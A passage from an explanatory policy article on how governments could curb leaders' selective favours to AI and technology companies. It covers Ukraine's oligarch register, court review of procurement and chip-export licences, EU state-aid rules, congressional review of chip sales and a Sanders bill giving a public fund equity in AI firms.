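The National Security and Defence Council, which the president chairs, decides who belongs on the register. Petro Poroshenko, a former president and Volodymyr Zelensky's main rival, was an obvious candidate. He transferred his television channels to their journalists shortly after parliament passed the law. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, said in 2023 that Ukraine should not apply the law. It objected to singling out individuals and recommended stronger rules on competition, media ownership and party finance instead. The government planned to postpone the register until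 after the war.

An American version would probably cover Musk, who meets at least the wealth, politics and media criteria. It would also let a president threaten him with registration during a quarrel and withdraw the threat afterwards. A donation limit would restrict Musk whether or not he was on good terms with the president.

### Rules against selective favour

Equal-treatment rules limit the leader as well as the owners, because they restrict what he can offer them. American procurement law already does this in part, by generally requiring open competition and letting losing companies challenge awards. SpaceX sued the Air Force in 2014 for buying rocket launches from a competitor without competitive bidding, and dropped the case the next year after the Air Force agreed to open more launches to competition.

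Chip exporters have much weaker protection. The 2018 export control law exempts licensing decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies, so a company has little recourse if officials approve a competitor's application and refuse its own. Congress could remove the exemption and require officials to publish the criteria and reasons for each decision, except for military secrets.

The AI OVERWATCH Act relies on Congress instead of the courts. It would let Congress review sales of advanced chips to China and other rivals, much as it reviews large arms sales. That would force the president to reveal more of his bargains. But Congress has never blocked an arms sale by resolution, because the president can veto such resolutions.

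The European Union has a stronger rule. Member governments may not normally give a company a selective advantage that distorts trade, and they must publish most individual awards above €100,000. In 2024 the EU's highest court upheld an order for Apple to pay Ireland about €13 billion in back taxes, although Ireland had fought the order. The European Commission can enforce this rule partly because national leaders don't control it, whereas no comparable body has authority over an American president.

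Courts can also be too slow for companies whose technology soon goes out of date. The Apple case ended eight years after the Commission's order. Anthropic won temporary protection 17 days after it sued, but the other court refused to suspend the company's exclusion from military systems. Equal-treatment rules would therefore need quick interim rulings from judges willing to question national security claims.

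Washington Monthly expects little federal progress while Trump is president and suggests starting with states' own purchasing and competition laws. No single leader controls all 50 states, which reduces the danger of abuse, but AI companies can often play one state off against another.

### Lost investment and foreign rivals

Opponents of the Sanders bill expect it to put American companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad, according to The Center Square. The bill would still treat many companies as American if they moved their legal seat overseas, but it can't stop founders from starting their next company abroad. American Action Forum objects that the bill would override the company bylaws and shareholder votes that normally govern new shares.

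The bill would particularly discourage companies that need outside money, because each time a company sold new shares, it would have to give the fund an equal number. Suppose a company worth $100 billion, already half owned by the fund, raises another $10 billion. The new investors will insist on shares worth $10 billion, so the existing private owners' stake falls from $50 billion to $45 billion, and the fund gains that $5 billion.

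Google can now avoid such costs by paying for AI with its advertising profits. But the bill would give companies 90 days to separate their AI businesses from their other businesses, and would then bar companies with other kinds of business from owning them. Google's advertising business could still lend to the separated AI company, but because it could not own shares, it would have much less reason to pay for the company's growth. Older businesses supply much of the money that the largest technology companies invest in AI, so this part of the bill could reduce investment more than the tax would.

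CoinGape quotes Trump making the usual argument about foreign rivals in its simplest form: "Whoever wins AI wins." The argument has some force against a measure that takes half of every large American AI company and none of their Chinese competitors, but much less against donation limits, expiry dates for votes or published reasons for licences, which take no money from research. Equal treatment could even encourage investment by companies that lack friends in the White House.

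China has also kept its AI industry growing while restricting founders more severely than any of these American bills would. DeepSeek has attracted investors despite limits on its employees' travel. But some of those investors were state-backed, so this doesn't prove that private investors would accept similar restrictions in the United States.
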